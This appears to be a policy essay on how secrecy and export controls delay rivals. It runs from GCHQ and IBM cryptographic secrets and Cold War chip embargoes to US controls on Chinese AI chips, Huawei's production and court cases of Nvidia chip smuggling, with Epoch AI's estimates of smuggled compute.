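Before the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange encrypted messages first had to share a key, and delivering keys was difficult for the armed forces. James Ellis worked on the problem at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. In *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*, he recalls finding an idea in a wartime report from Bell Telephone. The person receiving a call would add noise to the line to drown out the speech for an eavesdropper, then subtract the noise. The two callers needed no shared secret, because the receiver took part in hiding the message. In January 1970 Ellis proved that ordinary encryption could also work without a shared secret in principle, but he couldn't find a practical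 way to do it.

Clifford Cocks, a young mathematician who had been at GCHQ for about six weeks, solved the problem overnight in 1973. In his method the receiver chooses two large prime numbers and gives out only their product. Anyone can use the product to encrypt a message, but decrypting it requires the original primes, and working them out from a large product is extremely slow. Malcolm Williamson, a colleague, soon devised a second method. Two people agree openly on a number x and a modulus q, and each picks a secret number, a or b. They send each other x^a and x^b, calculated modulo q, which means keeping only the remainder after division by q. Each then raises what they received to their own secret power:

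> (x^b)^a = (x^a)^b = x^(ab) (mod q)

Both now have the same number to use as a key, and an eavesdropper who has seen only x^a and x^b can't easily calculate it.

Outsiders rediscovered all of this within a few years. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman described the general idea, now known as public-key cryptography, in June 1976 and published a key exchange like Williamson's that November. In April 1977 Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT circulated essentially the same method as Cocks's.

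The other secret was a way of attacking ciphers. IBM designed DES in the early 1970s, and Coppersmith (1994), in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*, revealed that he and his colleagues on the design team had known about differential cryptanalysis by 1974. In this attack, the codebreaker gets a machine to encrypt many pairs of messages that differ in a known way. DES combines bits of the message with bits of the key by an operation written ⊕, which gives 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they match. If a and b are corresponding parts of the two messages and k is part of the key, then:

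> (a ⊕ k) ⊕ (b ⊕ k) = a ⊕ b

The unknown key cancels out, so the codebreaker knows how the two inputs to the next step differ. That step looks up each input in a table, and some differences between the results are more likely than others. The codebreaker can eventually deduce the key by following the likely differences through all 16 rounds of scrambling.

IBM chose the tables in DES to make such patterns as rare as possible. It published the complete cipher but not the reasons for its design. After discussions with the NSA, the company had decided that explaining the design would reveal a technique that worked against many other ciphers, and that the United States would then lose an advantage over other countries. The choices IBM left unexplained made DES stronger, although many outsiders suspected that they hid a deliberate weakness.

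Bert den Boer published some of the ideas behind differential cryptanalysis in 1988, and Sean Murphy published the method in 1990. In July of that year, Biham and Shamir used it to break an eight-round version of DES in a few minutes on a personal computer (*Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems*, 1990).

| Secret | Known to insiders | Published by outsiders | Raw lag |
|---|---|---|---|
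| The idea of public-key cryptography | January 1970 | June 1976 | 6 years 5 months |
| Cocks's method | November 1973 | April 1977 | 3 years 4 months |
| Differential cryptanalysis | 1974 | 1990 | About 16 years |

For these secrets, unlike the atomic bomb, the raw lag is close to the delay, because a mathematician who read the GCHQ or IBM work could have used it almost at once, without building anything. All three delays were therefore durable, and much longer than any the export rules imposed on a determined user.

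### Why one secret lasted so much longer

As computer networks spread, outsiders had a good reason to look for public-key cryptography. Diffie and Hellman wanted a way for many users to exchange keys. The hardest part seems to have been asking the question. Ellis's colleagues made little progress for years, and some thought his idea was crazy. Cocks said in Chalkdust's *In conversation with Clifford Cocks* that it helped to hear the problem in mathematical terms and not to know how many people had already failed to solve it. The MIT group took only ten months to solve the problem after Diffie and Hellman raised it publicly.

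GCHQ underestimated how close its rivals were. In July 1976 Ellis wrote in a classified paper that Diffie and Hellman had little idea how to make their proposal work. According to Bomgardner's *Non-Secret Encryption*, a history from the NSA's historical centre, they managed it a month later. By October an NSA official had written a memo conceding that the secret was out.

Differential cryptanalysis was harder for outsiders to discover, partly because IBM already knew of the attack and had built DES, the obvious cipher to study, to resist it. Researchers made progress when they had an easier target, a Japanese cipher called FEAL. Den Boer's 1988 work dealt with FEAL, and Biham and Shamir say in *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard* that FEAL prompted the first version of their attack. They had started in 1988, so outsiders took only about two years to find the attack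 once they were studying an easier cipher.

As far as the public record shows, both secrets ended through rediscovery, not through a leak or theft. Few people at IBM knew about differential cryptanalysis. Coppersmith lists ten developers of DES, including himself, and several consultants. GCHQ, however, shared Cocks's method with allied agencies. If each wait was typical, the rate of rediscovery was very roughly 0.3 per year for Cocks's method and 0.06 per year for differential cryptanalysis. Two cases are too few to make these figures reliable, and are also a biased sample, because nobody can count the secrets that agencies still keep and historians rarely write about those that lasted only a few weeks.

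GCHQ and IBM also got very different value from their secrets. GCHQ didn't use Cocks's method at the time because it would have been slow and expensive on 1970s computers. Schneier argues in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* that the agency never understood the significance of what it had found. IBM, by contrast, used its knowledge to protect every DES user from an attack that most had never heard of. A technique can therefore do a lot of good while it stays secret, if its owner can build the benefits into a product without revealing how they work.

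Once outsiders were doing good work, the authorities mostly failed to stop them from publishing. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) recounts that an NSA employee warned an engineering society that a presentation by Hellman's group might violate export law. The university consulted its lawyers, and the presentation then went ahead. The NSA also hoped that an advisory committee would recommend legal limits on research, but the committee proposed only that authors voluntarily send their papers to the agency for comment.

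### What carries over to AI

Model weights are as easy to copy as PGP was, so export rules can discourage a company from publishing them but can't undo a release. If a training technique is already public, a rule against exporting it would achieve as little as the rules did against PGP, and a US court might strike down such a rule on free-speech grounds.

Secret techniques inside a closed model are better protected than RC4 was, because users receive only the model's answers, while RSA had to give customers software that contained its cipher. The secrets at GCHQ and IBM are a closer comparison, but AI developers will probably keep theirs for less time. Public cryptography was a tiny field in 1974, whereas several well-funded laboratories are now working on the same problems in AI. Rivals can also learn from a new model what is possible, while outsiders got no such clue from GCHQ because it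 never used its method.

Slowing mass adoption does less to reduce some AI risks than it did to preserve surveillance. The NSA benefited whenever millions of people left their messages unencrypted, even if a few thousand used PGP. If the worry is that a model could help someone build a biological weapon, one capable group with a copy is enough, and it makes little difference that most people use something weaker. Delay matters more if the concern is a rival's economy or armed forces, which would need the technology on a large scale. Even then, the 1990s method depended on American companies dominating the market, and customers who cared enough could turn to Brokat.

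The biggest difference between encryption and AI is the hardware they need. PGP ran on computers people already owned, so anyone with a copy could use it. Someone who copies the weights of a large AI model still needs the chips to run it. The National Research Council committee thought that governments could control encryption hardware much like traditional munitions, but by then software could do the same job. The chips that run the largest AI models have no such substitute, which gives governments a means of control that they lacked with encryption.

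## Embargoes on the machines that make chips

Western governments spent much of the Cold War trying to keep chips, and the machines that make them, out of the Soviet Union. From 1950 they coordinated their restrictions through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom. Members agreed on lists of weapons, nuclear goods and civilian products with military uses, and each government enforced the lists at home. The civilian list came to include computers, integrated circuits and chipmaking equipment. CoCom lasted until 1994 and eventually included Japan, Australia and every NATO country except Iceland.

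### Soviet copies of Western chips

In 1962 Soviet leaders made Zelenograd, a new town outside Moscow, the centre of their microelectronics industry. According to Chris Miller's history *Chip War* (2022), the minister in charge gave his engineers an American integrated circuit and three months to copy it exactly. Copying remained the policy for decades. The American computer maker Digital Equipment, knowing that Soviet engineers were studying its products, etched a taunt in Russian onto one of its chips. Intelligence officers collected samples and documents, while front companies bought the production equipment. One network, run by the West German businessman Werner Bruchhausen through companies in southern California, shipped American machines to the Soviet bloc between 1977 and 1980. Its staff had told the manufacturers that the goods would stay in the United States or be exported legally.

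Miller reports that a 1985 CIA study found Soviet factories regularly produced replicas of Intel and Motorola chips about five years after the originals. US intelligence agencies attributed much of the Soviet progress to illegally acquired Western equipment.

How much of the five-year lag CoCom caused depends on whether the Soviet Union wanted to buy chips or make them. If it only wanted chips for its missiles and computers, the controls caused most of the lag, because without them it could have bought chips soon after their release. If it wanted to make its own, much of the lag would have remained even without controls. A copyist can't start until the original is available, and then has to develop a production process that can't be worked out from the chip alone. Soviet factories also struggled with impure materials and unreliable machinery.

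East Germany shows how far a working prototype can be from mass production. In September 1988 its engineers presented a prototype one-megabit memory chip. The Japanese company Toshiba had already been mass-producing such chips for about two years, and East Germany collapsed before reaching large-scale production.

Another part of Toshiba, its subsidiary Toshiba Machine, was responsible for CoCom's most notorious failure. In the early 1980s it sold a Leningrad shipyard milling machines that could shape large propellers along nine axes at once, with computer controls supplied by the Norwegian arms manufacturer Kongsberg. The sellers told licensing officials that the equipment was a simpler type that CoCom allowed, and the deal stayed secret until an employee of a Japanese trading firm reported it at the end of 1985. A more precisely shaped propeller makes less noise, and the US Navy tracked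 submarines by listening for them. The sale was worth about $17 million, and American officials thought restoring the Navy's advantage would cost billions.

Those estimates probably overstated the machines' effect. Soviet submarines had been getting quieter before the machines arrived, and the American spy John Walker had told Moscow how easily the US Navy could follow them. Still, a diverted machine tool can do more damage than a diverted product because it goes on making products for years, and the same is true of chipmaking equipment.

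### Why lithography is hard to copy

A chip factory builds circuits in layers. For each layer, a lithography machine projects a pattern onto a silicon wafer coated with a light-sensitive film, and other machines then etch the pattern into the wafer or add material. The finest pattern that one exposure can print depends on the light and the optics:

> finest half-pitch = k × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

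The half-pitch is half the distance from one line to the next. The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the optics gather. The factor k reflects how well the factory controls everything else, and it can't fall below 0.25 in a single exposure.

The best deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres and put a layer of water between the lens and the wafer, which raises the aperture to 1.35. With k at 0.28, they can print a half-pitch of about 40 nanometres. Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines use a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres and, in the standard version, an aperture of 0.33, which gives about 11 nanometres. A factory without EUV can still make a fine pattern through multiple patterning, which exposes the same layer several times so that each pass fills the gaps left by the last. This takes longer, and a small misalignment between passes can ruin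 the chip.

EUV light is difficult to produce and to steer. Inside the machine, a laser hits about 50,000 droplets of molten tin per second and turns them into a plasma that emits the light. Air and glass absorb EUV light, so the machine keeps it in a vacuum and steers it with mirrors. The German company Zeiss polishes the mirrors so smooth that if one were the size of Germany, its highest bump would be less than a millimetre tall.

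Only ASML, a Dutch company, sells EUV machines, and it relies on thousands of suppliers. A spy who stole ASML's drawings would still need equivalents of two German firms, Zeiss for the mirrors and Trumpf for the laser. Those firms depend on specialised instruments and on staff with decades of practice. Much of their skill is tacit knowledge, learned on the job and rarely written down. Customers also need ASML's engineers and spare parts to keep a machine running, so an embargo can hurt a factory that already has one.

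A factory that has all the equipment must then get enough of its chips to work. The share that work is the yield. If defects fall randomly across a wafer, a larger chip is more likely to contain one:

> yield = e^(−defects per unit of area × chip area)

A factory's ability to make good phone processors is weak evidence that it can make large AI chips, because a larger chip is more likely to contain a defect. In an example from Epoch AI's 2026 study of the Chinese company Huawei's AI chips, if 70% of phone chips measuring 137 square millimetres work, only 12% of chips measuring 800 square millimetres will work at the same defect rate. Each Huawei AI chip contains two pieces of processing silicon, called dies. Apparently in response to this problem, Huawei shrank each die from about 665 square millimetres in its 2025 model to about 400 in the next. At the defect rate in the example, that would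 raise the share of working dies from 18% to 35%, but it leaves the chip with less silicon to calculate with.

Gilli and Gilli (2019), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, argue that advanced technology in general has become harder to imitate. International relations scholars had tended to assume that latecomers benefit from free riding on the leader's research. Free riding worked for Imperial Germany, which commissioned a battleship comparable to Britain's *Dreadnought* less than three years after the original. China has struggled far more to match American stealth fighters, despite its cyber-espionage. Gilli and Gilli explain the difference by arguing that weapons have grown more complex, and that this has outweighed the effects of globalisation and easier communication. In an interview with Gady (2019), *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can't Steal Its Way*, they said that complexity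 has greatly reduced what a country gains from industrial espionage and reverse engineering.

Michael Horowitz and Shahryar Pasandideh replied to the article in the same journal, in the exchange *Military-Technological Imitation and Rising Powers* (Horowitz, Pasandideh and colleagues, 2019). The argument has a limit that matters especially for chips, which is that complexity protects a particular machine, but a rival may not need that machine if it can get the same result with worse ones.

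### The controls on China since 2019

The Chinese chip manufacturer SMIC had ordered an EUV machine from ASML, but under American pressure the Dutch government let the export licence lapse in mid-2019. Other controls followed:

| Date | New restriction |
|---|---|
| September 2020 | The US stops TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, from manufacturing for Huawei |
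| October 2022 | The US restricts AI chips, advanced chipmaking equipment and Americans' work for advanced Chinese factories |
| July to September 2023 | Japan and then the Netherlands restrict more equipment, including newer DUV machines |
| December 2024 | The US restricts high-bandwidth memory and further equipment |

These controls did not stop SMIC from making 7-nanometre chips. (The name labels a generation of manufacturing processes and no longer matches any measurement on the chip.) TSMC had made its first 7-nanometre chips in 2018 without EUV, using multiple patterning on DUV machines. SMIC used the same approach, and Huawei put the chips in a phone in 2023. SMIC was about five years behind TSMC at this level, but it had already been about four years behind with its previous generation, before it was refused any machines. The controls therefore caused little of the lag at that level.

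The next steps have been harder. According to Epoch AI, SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for its newest chips. SMIC's next process should increase that density by only about 20%, and Epoch AI expects the twofold gap to last through 2030. *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap* (Lee, 2026) reports that a teardown of a phone processor made with SMIC's newest process found that density had improved but a large gap in efficiency remained.

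SMIC doesn't publish its yields for these processes. The *Financial Times* reported in February 2025 that about 40% of Huawei's newest AI chips worked, twice the share a year earlier. That figure is a poor guide to SMIC's yields, because a later teardown found that TSMC had made the processing dies in Huawei's leading chip that year.

### How many AI chips Huawei can make

Epoch AI compares Huawei's production with Nvidia's, partly in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s that would have the same computing power.

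| | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips, 2025 | 800,000 | 4.5 million |
| AI chips, 2026 (estimate) | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| Total compute, 2026 (H100-equivalents) | 880,000 | 23 million |

Huawei's compute in 2026 therefore comes to less than 4% of Nvidia's. Each of its chips is also weaker. The Ascend 950DT, due in the last quarter of 2026, does about half as many calculations per second as the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030. These comparisons on paper leave out Nvidia's more mature software, which lets customers use more of each chip's capacity, and Huawei's attempt to compensate for its weaker chips by linking thousands of them into a single system. The performance of such a system is hard to judge because Huawei hasn't published the key measurements.

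The scarcest component is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data quickly. Of Huawei's 1.5 million chips in 2026, half use a slower kind of memory, only about 240,000 use Chinese HBM, and the rest use foreign HBM that Huawei had stockpiled or that smugglers brought in. Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei had to rely on Chinese HBM alone, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

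News from late 2026 supports this. In October CXMT, China's largest memory manufacturer, planned to start limited production of HBM3E, an advanced type of memory, within two months. *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026) relays a Reuters report that only 20% to 30% of its chips worked, against about 70% at SK Hynix, the South Korean market leader. In tests CXMT's memory performed more like the previous generation, HBM3. SK Hynix began mass-producing HBM3 in 2022 and HBM3E in early 2024, so the raw lag is about three years if CXMT's product is compared with HBM3E and about four and a half if it is compared with HBM3. Downing (2026) found in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* that no Chinese company was making HBM in volume as of 25 November.

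The shortage has raised prices. China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026) puts the Ascend 950DT at more than 250,000 yuan, or about $37,000, up 20% to 50% in two months. Epoch AI had assumed a price of $20,000, at which Nvidia's B300 offers 3.4 times as much computing per dollar as the Ascend chip. At the new price the B300 would offer more than six times as much, unless its own price has risen too.

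Sources disagree about whether memory is the main constraint. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) points to SMIC's limited manufacturing capacity. However, SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* estimates that SMIC can process 60,000 wafers per month on its advanced lines in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. Using all of that capacity for Huawei's AI chips would produce tens of millions of dies a year. Phone processors and other companies' chips also need those lines, so a small firm may well be short of SMIC capacity while Huawei is short of memory.

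In 2019, when TSMC still made its chips, Huawei released the Ascend 910. On paper, it did about 80% as many calculations per second as the A100, which Nvidia released nine months later. If continued access to TSMC would have kept Huawei about a year behind Nvidia, the controls caused two to three years of today's three-to-four-year lag in AI chips, which is a medium delay. The delay in accumulating a large stock of AI chips is probably longer, because Huawei's chips are both weaker and scarcer.

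### Leaks in the embargo

Some equipment and software reached China illegally. In February 2026 Applied Materials, a leading American equipment maker, agreed to pay about $252 million over unlicensed shipments to SMIC in 2021 and 2022, after the United States had put SMIC on its trade blacklist. The company sent ion implanters, which fire charged atoms into silicon to change how it conducts electricity, to its South Korean subsidiary for assembly and then to China.

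Cadence Design Systems, an American company that makes chip-design software, agreed in July 2025 to plead guilty and pay more than $140 million. Between 2015 and 2021 it had supplied a front for China's National University of Defense Technology, which the United States had blacklisted because it believed the university's supercomputers supported nuclear weapons work. In both cases the penalty came about four years after the last sales, so it may deter others but did not recover the goods.

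The penalty on Applied Materials was about twice the value of its shipments, which suggests that SMIC received equipment worth roughly $126 million. Chinese companies spent about $50 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024, most of it legally. Potkin reports in *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools* that ASML still earned about 16% of its sales in China in the first half of 2026. Legal sales of slightly older machines have therefore helped Chinese chipmaking far more than these diversions have.

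Chinese firms also stockpiled roughly 13 million stacks of HBM in the last months of 2024, before the memory controls began. Epoch AI estimates that the stockpile was enough for one to two million of Huawei's AI chips and would run out during 2026. The controls therefore had little effect on Huawei's memory supply for their first year or more. In 2024 Huawei also obtained about $500 million worth of 7-nanometre wafers from TSMC through an intermediary, Sophgo. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire counts nearly three million Huawei dies that TSMC made illicitly in 2023 and 2024.

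China can still import other equipment, including most of the machines that bond layers of processing silicon together. Huawei plans to stack such layers to compensate for SMIC's older process, starting with phone chips in 2026 and reaching its AI chips in 2030. According to Epoch AI, Chinese customers accounted for about 27% of sales at the Dutch company Besi, the leading maker of one type of bonding machine, in the first half of 2025 and for 45% in the last three months of that year. Nvidia is likely to stack its own chips two years before Huawei stacks its AI chips, using silicon from a much denser process.

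### China's own lithography machines

In July 2026 Reuters reported that Aishengna, a state-owned company in Shanghai, had begun producing immersion DUV machines, which use a layer of water. It planned to make about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027. The machine still needed testing, and Reuters's source said it was far from matching ASML's. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) compares five machines per year with ASML's 130. Chinese companies are much stronger in etching and deposition equipment.

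A month earlier, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had predicted that China would not make such machines on a commercial scale until the mid-2030s. *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026), an article on ChinaTechNews.com, presents the new machines as an embarrassment for that forecast. But the forecast could still be right, because five untested machines are not commercial-scale production. Nobody has published how many wafers the machines can process accurately, month after month, which is what matters to a factory.

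Aishengna absorbed teams from Yuliangsheng, a start-up linked to Huawei that had already tested a DUV prototype, but the new machines also have a supply problem. *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that China's flagship DUV machine uses Zeiss lenses of a type that Zeiss sells only to ASML. If so, China has learned to assemble the machine but not yet to make its most difficult part.

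China is further from making its own EUV machines. In December 2025 Reuters reported that Chinese scientists had built a prototype. According to Semafor's summary of the investigation, *China advances on its AI 'Manhattan Project'* (2025), former ASML engineers had worked on it under false names, using parts from older ASML machines. These engineers brought tacit knowledge that stolen documents could not have supplied. The prototype produced EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. StratNews Global's *China's Manhattan Project Targets Semiconductors* reports that the precision optics remained a major difficulty.

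According to TrendForce's *China Reportedly Builds EUV Prototype Using Older ASML Components, Eyes 2028 Chipmaking* (2025), the Chinese government wanted working chips from the prototype by 2028, but 2030 was thought more realistic. In Tom's Hardware's *China's EUV technology 'at a similar stage to ASML in 2004'*, one analyst compared the Chinese effort to ASML's in 2004. ASML's customers began mass-producing chips with EUV about 15 years after that stage. China could move faster, because it knows that the approach works and can study ASML's machines. In *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (October 2026), Jo was still sceptical of Chinese claims of a breakthrough.

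The delay is unusually easy to estimate because SMIC had already ordered an EUV machine when the Dutch licence lapsed. SMIC would probably have received it in 2019 and needed perhaps three or four years to mass-produce chips with it. If China's own machines produce their first chips in 2030, with mass production later, the controls will have delayed Chinese EUV chips by at least seven years. The delay will be durable even if China meets the 2028 target.

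### Do controls speed up substitutes?

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the chip controls a failure in 2025. He argued that they had given Chinese competitors the motivation and government support to move faster, while American companies lost a huge market. By 2026 he put Nvidia's share of China's AI chip market at zero, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*. Huawei expected its AI chip revenue to grow about 60%, from $7.5 billion in 2025 to $12 billion in 2026. *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles* (Ma, 2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes industry observers who think the shift to domestic chips is irreversible whether Washington tightens or relaxes the rules.

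An embargo could plausibly help Chinese suppliers improve, because toolmakers and chip designers get better by working with demanding customers. As long as Chinese factories could buy the best foreign machines, they had little reason to try a weaker domestic one. Now Huawei funds Chinese lithography suppliers and pushes SMIC to use their machines. Something similar could happen with software. When the Chinese AI company DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's chips, it could not complete a run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and it went back to Nvidia. But Huawei learns what to fix from each attempt, and Epoch AI thinks Huawei's software could eventually become competitive.

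Defenders of the controls reply that sales figures measure the wrong thing, because Huawei can earn more from customers with few alternatives even if its chips are falling further behind. McGuire calculated in December 2025 that Huawei would produce only about 4% of Nvidia's total computing power in 2026, even under assumptions he considered very aggressive. One was that Huawei made 800,000 chips in 2025, which he thought was twice the highest public estimate. Epoch AI now believes Huawei did make that many, but his conclusion about computing power has held up, partly because Nvidia's chips improved so much.

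Nvidia's lost market share is also a poor measure of the American controls' effect, because the Chinese government refused some of the chips that the United States allowed. China's campaign for self-sufficiency began before the controls. It set up a national chip investment fund in 2014, five years before SMIC lost its EUV machine. The controls probably made the campaign larger and more urgent, but China would have pursued it without them.

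Selling China more chips would have the drawback of increasing its computing power. In December 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would allow sales of Nvidia's H200 to China. McGuire estimated that selling three million H200s in one year would give China more computing power than its own factories could produce annually until 2028 or 2029. Such sales probably would not persuade Beijing to stop funding Huawei, which has already survived one cut-off and has good reason to expect another.

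The backfire argument is stronger over a longer period. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a 2025 report from a Washington think tank, supports the controls but concludes that they can only slow China down. It cites a promise by Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, that China would be more than 70% self-sufficient across the chip supply chain by 2028. Huawei has since moved up the launch of its Ascend 960 chip. Its 2025 roadmap scheduled the chip for late 2027, but AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026) reports that the first version is now due in the first quarter of that year.

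Even so, in Epoch AI's optimistic scenario for Chinese memory, Huawei produces only 12% to 18% as much computing power in 2030 as Nvidia is likely to produce in 2028. The controls would therefore have to speed up China's chip industry a great deal to cancel the delay they cause before 2030. The speedup might cancel the delay in the 2030s, especially if China masters EUV and no longer depends on foreign suppliers who can refuse to sell. Whether the controls are worthwhile therefore depends partly on how much the next few years of AI development matter compared with the decade after.

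## Court cases and estimates of AI chip smuggling

Huawei's AI chips are weaker than Nvidia's and much scarcer, so Chinese developers still want Nvidia's. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, looked at 22 notable models developed entirely in China whose training hardware was public. Only two were trained on Chinese chips. Since 2022, US rules have stopped Chinese companies from buying Nvidia's best chips legally, so some have bought them from smugglers and others have rented them in foreign data centres.

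### US rules since 2022

Washington has tightened its rules on AI chips for China four times and loosened them twice.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | The US requires a licence for the most powerful AI chips, such as Nvidia's A100, and by default refuses one for China |
| October 2023 | The US extends the rule to weaker chips, including versions that Nvidia had designed for China |
| April 2025 | The US also restricts the H20, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier rules |
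| July 2025 | The US lifts the H20 restriction, but China then restricts imports of the chip itself |
| January 2026 | The US starts to consider licences for the more powerful H200 case by case |
| November 2026 | The US restricts chips for foreign data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies |

In December 2026 a company still needs a licence to send an advanced AI chip to China. It may get one for the H200, but normally not for Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, such as the B200 and B300. Beijing could still refuse chips that have a licence. Reselling a restricted chip inside China breaks no Chinese law. Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad, but large rentals now require an American licence.

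In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a broader scheme, the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have set up worldwide licensing for advanced chips and controlled the export of some model weights. The rule never took effect, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide to the November 2026 changes by the law firm Morrison Foerster, the government has formally repealed most of the rule, including the export-control category for model weights.

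### How a smuggled server reaches China

For most of this period, a seller could ship AI chips to Malaysia or Singapore without a licence. A smuggler therefore needed a company there to pose as the final customer, and documents to support the claim. The shipment looked legal when it left the United States, and only the last leg, to China, broke the rules.

CNAS distinguishes two versions of this scheme. In one, shell companies buy fairly small batches of chips from resellers in third countries. In the other, a real cloud company buys large batches directly from a chip designer or server manufacturer, then sends some of the chips to China.

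The largest prosecution concerns Supermicro, a Californian company that builds servers with Nvidia's chips. The US Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, a March 2026 press release, summarises the indictment. Prosecutors allege that Yih-Shyan Liaw, a Supermicro co-founder, and Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office, arranged for a company in Southeast Asia to order servers as if for its own use. Supermicro assembled many of them in the United States and shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan, from which they went to the buyer. A logistics firm then repacked them in unmarked boxes for shipment to China.

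The alleged conspirators also had to deceive Supermicro's own compliance staff. They allegedly filled warehouses with thousands of non-working replica servers for an audit in August 2025. The Commerce Department planned its own inspection that December. Beforehand, security cameras filmed Ting-Wei Sun, a broker, and another man using a hair dryer to move labels and serial numbers onto the replicas. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* adds that, according to prosecutors, Sun then posed as an assistant at the buyer's law firm and answered the inspectors' questions.

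The Southeast Asian company bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors allege that most went to China, including at least $510 million worth during a few weeks in April and May 2025, the only period for which they give a figure. Sun pleaded guilty to four counts on 8 October 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and Chang has not appeared in court, according to Constantin's *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026). Supermicro is not a defendant and says its current senior leaders knew nothing of the scheme. Sun's plea establishes his own part in it, but no court has yet tested the case against Liaw and Chang or the allegations about the full $2.5 billion worth of servers.

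Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, may be a case of smuggling through a real cloud provider, but nobody has proved it. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips since 2023, while Nvidia counted about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The remaining chips, roughly 50,000, could be in China, in storage or somewhere else. On 17 November 2026, the Department of Justice (2026) confirmed in a joint statement with the Commerce Department that it was conducting a criminal investigation, but announced no charges.

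Megaspeed says it runs a lawful business, and it has hired outside lawyers to investigate. Associated Press' *Megaspeed says Alice Huang left in 2025 as company conducts internal probe* (2026) reports that Singapore's authorities questioned the former chief executive, Alice Huang, and withheld her passport. They suspected she had played down her role at the company but found insufficient evidence of a crime.

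Much smaller operations use the same method. Prosecutors in Florida allege that four people bought chips through Janford Realtor, a Tampa company that was never involved in any property deals, according to the Department of Justice. The group allegedly sent 400 A100s to China through Malaysia and Thailand. Fortune (2025) reports that the chips went in two shipments between October 2024 and January 2025, and that the authorities stopped two more.

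Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, have admitted their part in a scheme in which the company sold $160 million worth of Nvidia chips to Chinese businesses, according to CyberScoop's report on their plea agreement.

Other smugglers have declared their chips as tea or toys. In a Houston case, prosecutors allege that warehouse workers removed Nvidia's markings and added labels for a nonexistent brand, "SANDKYAN". In August 2026, Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people in connection with 130 servers containing B300 chips, and they say 74 of those servers reached China. The US Department of Justice says 17 people have been charged in six investigations under the Trump administration.

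Prosecution has been slow. The Supermicro scheme allegedly began around October 2023, more than two years before the indictment. CNAS estimated that smugglers had made about $140 million in profit on three deals reported in the press, more than twice the roughly $55 million a year that the Commerce Department was spending on enforcing export controls.

### Epoch AI's estimate

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) is the most detailed public estimate of how much compute smugglers had brought into China by the end of 2025. It starts with a list of cases from indictments and press investigations, leaving out attempts known to have failed. To add up different chips, it converts them into H100-equivalents, counting an A100 as about a third of an H100 and a B200 as about two and a half.

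The list totals about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Supermicro accounts for about 141,000 and Megaspeed for about 111,000, together 89% of the total. Hsu's admitted case adds 1,776, the number of chips believed to have reached China. Most of the total therefore depended on two cases that no court had decided when the estimate was made. Sun later pleaded guilty, which makes the Supermicro entry more credible but does not confirm its size.

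Epoch AI used two models to get from this list to an estimate of all smuggling. The diversion model starts from chips leaving legitimate channels outside China:

> smuggled compute = alleged compute × share that really reached China ÷ share of smuggling that comes to light

The resale model starts from dealers inside China:

> smuggled chips = number of dealers × chips sold per dealer ÷ share of smuggled chips that pass through dealers

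For 2024, Epoch AI assumed between 38 and 150 dealers, following CNAS. It also assumed that each dealer sells between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year, and that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through dealers. For example, if 75 dealers sold 1,600 chips each, they would sell 120,000 chips, and the total smuggled would be about 146,000. The wide range for sales greatly affects the estimate, because a few very large dealers could outsell all the others combined. During the months when the United States restricted the H20, one dealer reportedly sold almost $400 million worth of chips.

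Nobody knows the true values of the inputs, so Epoch AI ran each model many times with values drawn at random from the ranges it considered plausible, a method called Monte Carlo simulation.

| | Median (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Diversion model | 530,000 | 180,000 to 1.6 million |
| Resale model | 700,000 | 230,000 to 2.3 million |
| Combined | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

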